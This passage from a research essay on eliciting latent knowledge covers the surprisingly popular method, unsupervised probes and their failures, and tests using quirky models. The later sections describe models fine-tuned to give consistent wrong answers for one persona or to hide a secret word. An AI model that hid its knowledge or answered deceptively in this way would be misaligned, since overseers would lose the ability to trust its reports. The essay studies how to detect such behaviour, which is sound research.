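labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 877 labels. Having 1,024 heads with the same gap would raise it only to about 2,100, but halving the gap would quadruple it. A long list of candidate concepts is therefore less of a problem than two candidates that almost always agree.

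The labels also have to be right more than half the time. If a reviewer is right about 80% of disagreement items, and the mistakes are independent, seven labels identify the correct head 97% of the time. If the reviewer is right about only 40%, roughly the rate for educators on the claim about dyslexia, seven labels identify it 29% of the time, which is worse than the 40% chance with a single label. Collecting more labels lowers the chance further.

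The first stage also has difficulty with truth and popular belief, because the penalty discourages two heads from settling on such similar concepts. If the two concepts agree on 90% of the claims and each marks half of them true, their mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1. A developer could reduce the problem by choosing unlabelled claims from subjects where people are often wrong. If truth and popular belief disagreed on half of the claims, spread evenly over true and false ones, the mutual information would be zero. The developer would need some idea of where people make mistakes, but not the correct answers.

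The number of heads also matters. Lee and colleagues tried images that combined four separate pictures, each of which predicted the label. Two heads found fewer of the features than four did. Even with four heads on the larger images, accuracy on one feature was only 52.7%, barely above chance. If no head has learned the intended concept, labels can only select the best of the wrong ones.

### Subtracting predicted opinion

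In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) describe a way to correct some popular mistakes without any labels. They ask people what they think the answer is and how many others they expect to agree, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly said "yes", and they expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg generally expected most people to get it wrong. On average, people therefore predicted more "yes" answers than there were, so "no" was surprisingly popular.

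A simple model shows why confidence can't serve the same purpose. In it, each person receives a private clue pointing to "yes" or "no". If Philadelphia is the capital, 95% (20 in 21) of the clues point to "yes", and if it isn't, 67% still do. People know these rates and begin with odds of 7 to 5 that it is the capital. For the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, 67% of the clues point to "yes" if that is correct and 17% if it isn't, and people begin with odds of 2 to 1 against.

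| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by those who answer "yes" | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by those who answer "no" | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions because each prediction is a compromise between the two possible situations. In the Philadelphia case, every prediction lies between 67% and 95%, so the actual vote of 67% must fall below the average prediction.

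Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the answer best supported by the available evidence when people reason in this idealised way. Across 490 questions in their experiments, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted that opinion would be split fairly evenly, which left little for the method to correct.

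Looking for surprisingly popular answers also helped with art prices. An individual art professional had about a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

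### Surprising popularity with language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the surprisingly popular method to groups of language models and found it less accurate than a majority vote. In a simulation of two-option questions with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority vote was 85.1% accurate and the surprisingly popular answer was 79.9% accurate. They suggest that the method has less to correct because language models share fewer systematic mistakes than human crowds do.

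However, unlike human predictions, the predictions in this version contain nothing specific to a given question. Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree across a whole dataset, after shuffling the order of the options. In the human version, people who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted on that question, and this exposes the mistake. The main theorem also assumes that the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which rules out a shared misconception, although an appendix relaxes this assumption.

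An inverse rule, which uses the prediction a model would have made if it had given a different answer, did better, reaching 90.5% in the simulation. But shared mistakes were still difficult. On multiple-choice exam questions where at least two of four strong models had picked the same wrong option, the inverse rule was right 18.7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for a majority vote. Weighting the models by their estimated accuracy raised this to 24.8%.

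A version closer to the original would ask one base model what share of people would call each claim true and what share people would expect to call it true. Pretraining text contains evidence about both, since people write down their own beliefs and complain about everyone else's. If the model estimated that 67% of people would say "yes" about Philadelphia and that people would expect 81% to say it, the difference would point to "no".

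The margin could be very small, though. In the survey of brain myths, 93% of the public endorsed the claim about learning styles. People's average prediction of that figure would have to lie between 93% and 100% for "false" to be surprisingly popular, so an error of a few points in either estimate could reverse the result. A model might also estimate people's opinions more accurately than their guesses about others' opinions, because people write about those guesses less often.

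### Why this might not work for values

Surprise is informative about a fact because the fact affects what people know. For example, people who have looked at a map of Pennsylvania would have answered differently if the capital had been elsewhere. Those who know the answer can also understand why others get it wrong.

It is much less clear that this applies to values. Suppose 3% of people think that all music is sinful. They know that few people agree with them and predict 3%, while everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.1%, so "music is sinful" is surprisingly popular. The method has only found a minority that other people underestimate. In 1780 the same calculation might have favoured the opponents of slavery, but only because other people underestimated how many of them there were.

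The calculation can't distinguish moral insight from an unusual upbringing, although if there are moral facts, the minority may in some cases have noticed one that others missed. Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method for questions such as artistic merit, where the answer can't be checked. But the theorem applies only if people's votes depend on which answer is correct, and whether they do is disputed for questions about values.

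Fringe theories could cause a similar problem on factual questions. If 5% of people think the moon landing was a hoax and everyone else guesses that only 2% do, the hoax answer is surprisingly popular. The method is most promising for mistakes that informed people know are common, and least promising when a minority is confident in a false belief that few others share.

### Planted rivals and changed prompts

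Each of these proposals leaves some rival in place. Researchers can test a new method in at least three ways:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a good method should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rival | Adds a prominent feature that is unrelated to truth | Stay accurate on the items where the feature points to the wrong answer |
| Changed prompt | Rewords the request without changing its meaning | Give the same labels |
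| Systematically wrong model | Trains a model to make consistent mistakes in some contexts | Recover the correct answers in those contexts |

Cluster normalisation does well on some planted rivals but fails when the prompt changes. The researchers tested it on CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many common misconceptions, using the three kinds of prompt from the experiment with Professor Smith. With Mistral-7B, the top principal component was 66% accurate under the default prompt and 79% when the prompt asked for care, with or without the professor. Cluster normalisation changed none of these figures. A probe trained with labels reached 81% under all three prompts, so the activations contained the answers, and the wording affected how well the unsupervised method found them.

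The planted rival should also suit the method being tested. A random word is a fair test of a method that removes distractions, but a method meant to resist misconceptions should be tested with a rival that, like a belief, gives "Yes" and "No" opposite values.

### Models trained to be wrong

The third kind of test uses quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make consistent mistakes for Bob. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 of them, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he decides based on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

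The most demanding test trains a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and applies it to hard questions with Bob. This resembles a developer who can check simple answers from a reliable source but needs to judge difficult ones from an unreliable source. The probe's score is how much of the gap it closes between a probe that follows Bob and one that has learned the truth from Alice's hard questions.

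| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, from both characters | 15% |
| Top principal component | All questions, from both characters | 36% |

The last two rows are closest to how a developer would use an unsupervised method, and they show the worst results. CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.58 there, not far above chance, compared with about 0.79 for the best probe with labels. Results varied a lot between tasks, and on science questions CCS did worse than the probe that followed Bob.

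The difference between the two CCS rows suggests that choosing whose text to train on itself provides valuable information. Once Bob's questions are in the mixture, CCS could easily find "what this character will answer" instead of truth, or any other feature that distinguishes Bob from Alice. A developer who could filter out unreliable speakers might get much of the benefit of labels without writing any, but would first have to know which speakers were reliable.

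Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probe's output at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example lay from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method needs only trusted examples, with no examples of untruthful behaviour. It would probably miss a popular misconception, because a model may repeat one using the same process it uses to answer correctly.

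Later studies have trained models to hide other kinds of knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. This task has no rival answer key, so it tests whether a method can find hidden information, not whether it can choose between two concepts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on such knowledge. These reports would need the same tests as a probe's output, since a persona can have mistaken beliefs of its own.

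Quirky models make the task easier than it would be in practice because Bob's name marks the mistakes, while a shared misconception has no such marker. A harder test would continue a base model's pretraining on text in which almost every author repeats an invented myth and a few careful ones contradict it. The researcher would know the correct answer and could vary how many authors repeat the myth to find when a method begins to return it.

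Even a good set of tests can become less informative with repeated use, because researchers keep the methods that happen to pass. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Anyone proposing a new elicitation method could likewise hold out some of the planted rivals and quirky models.
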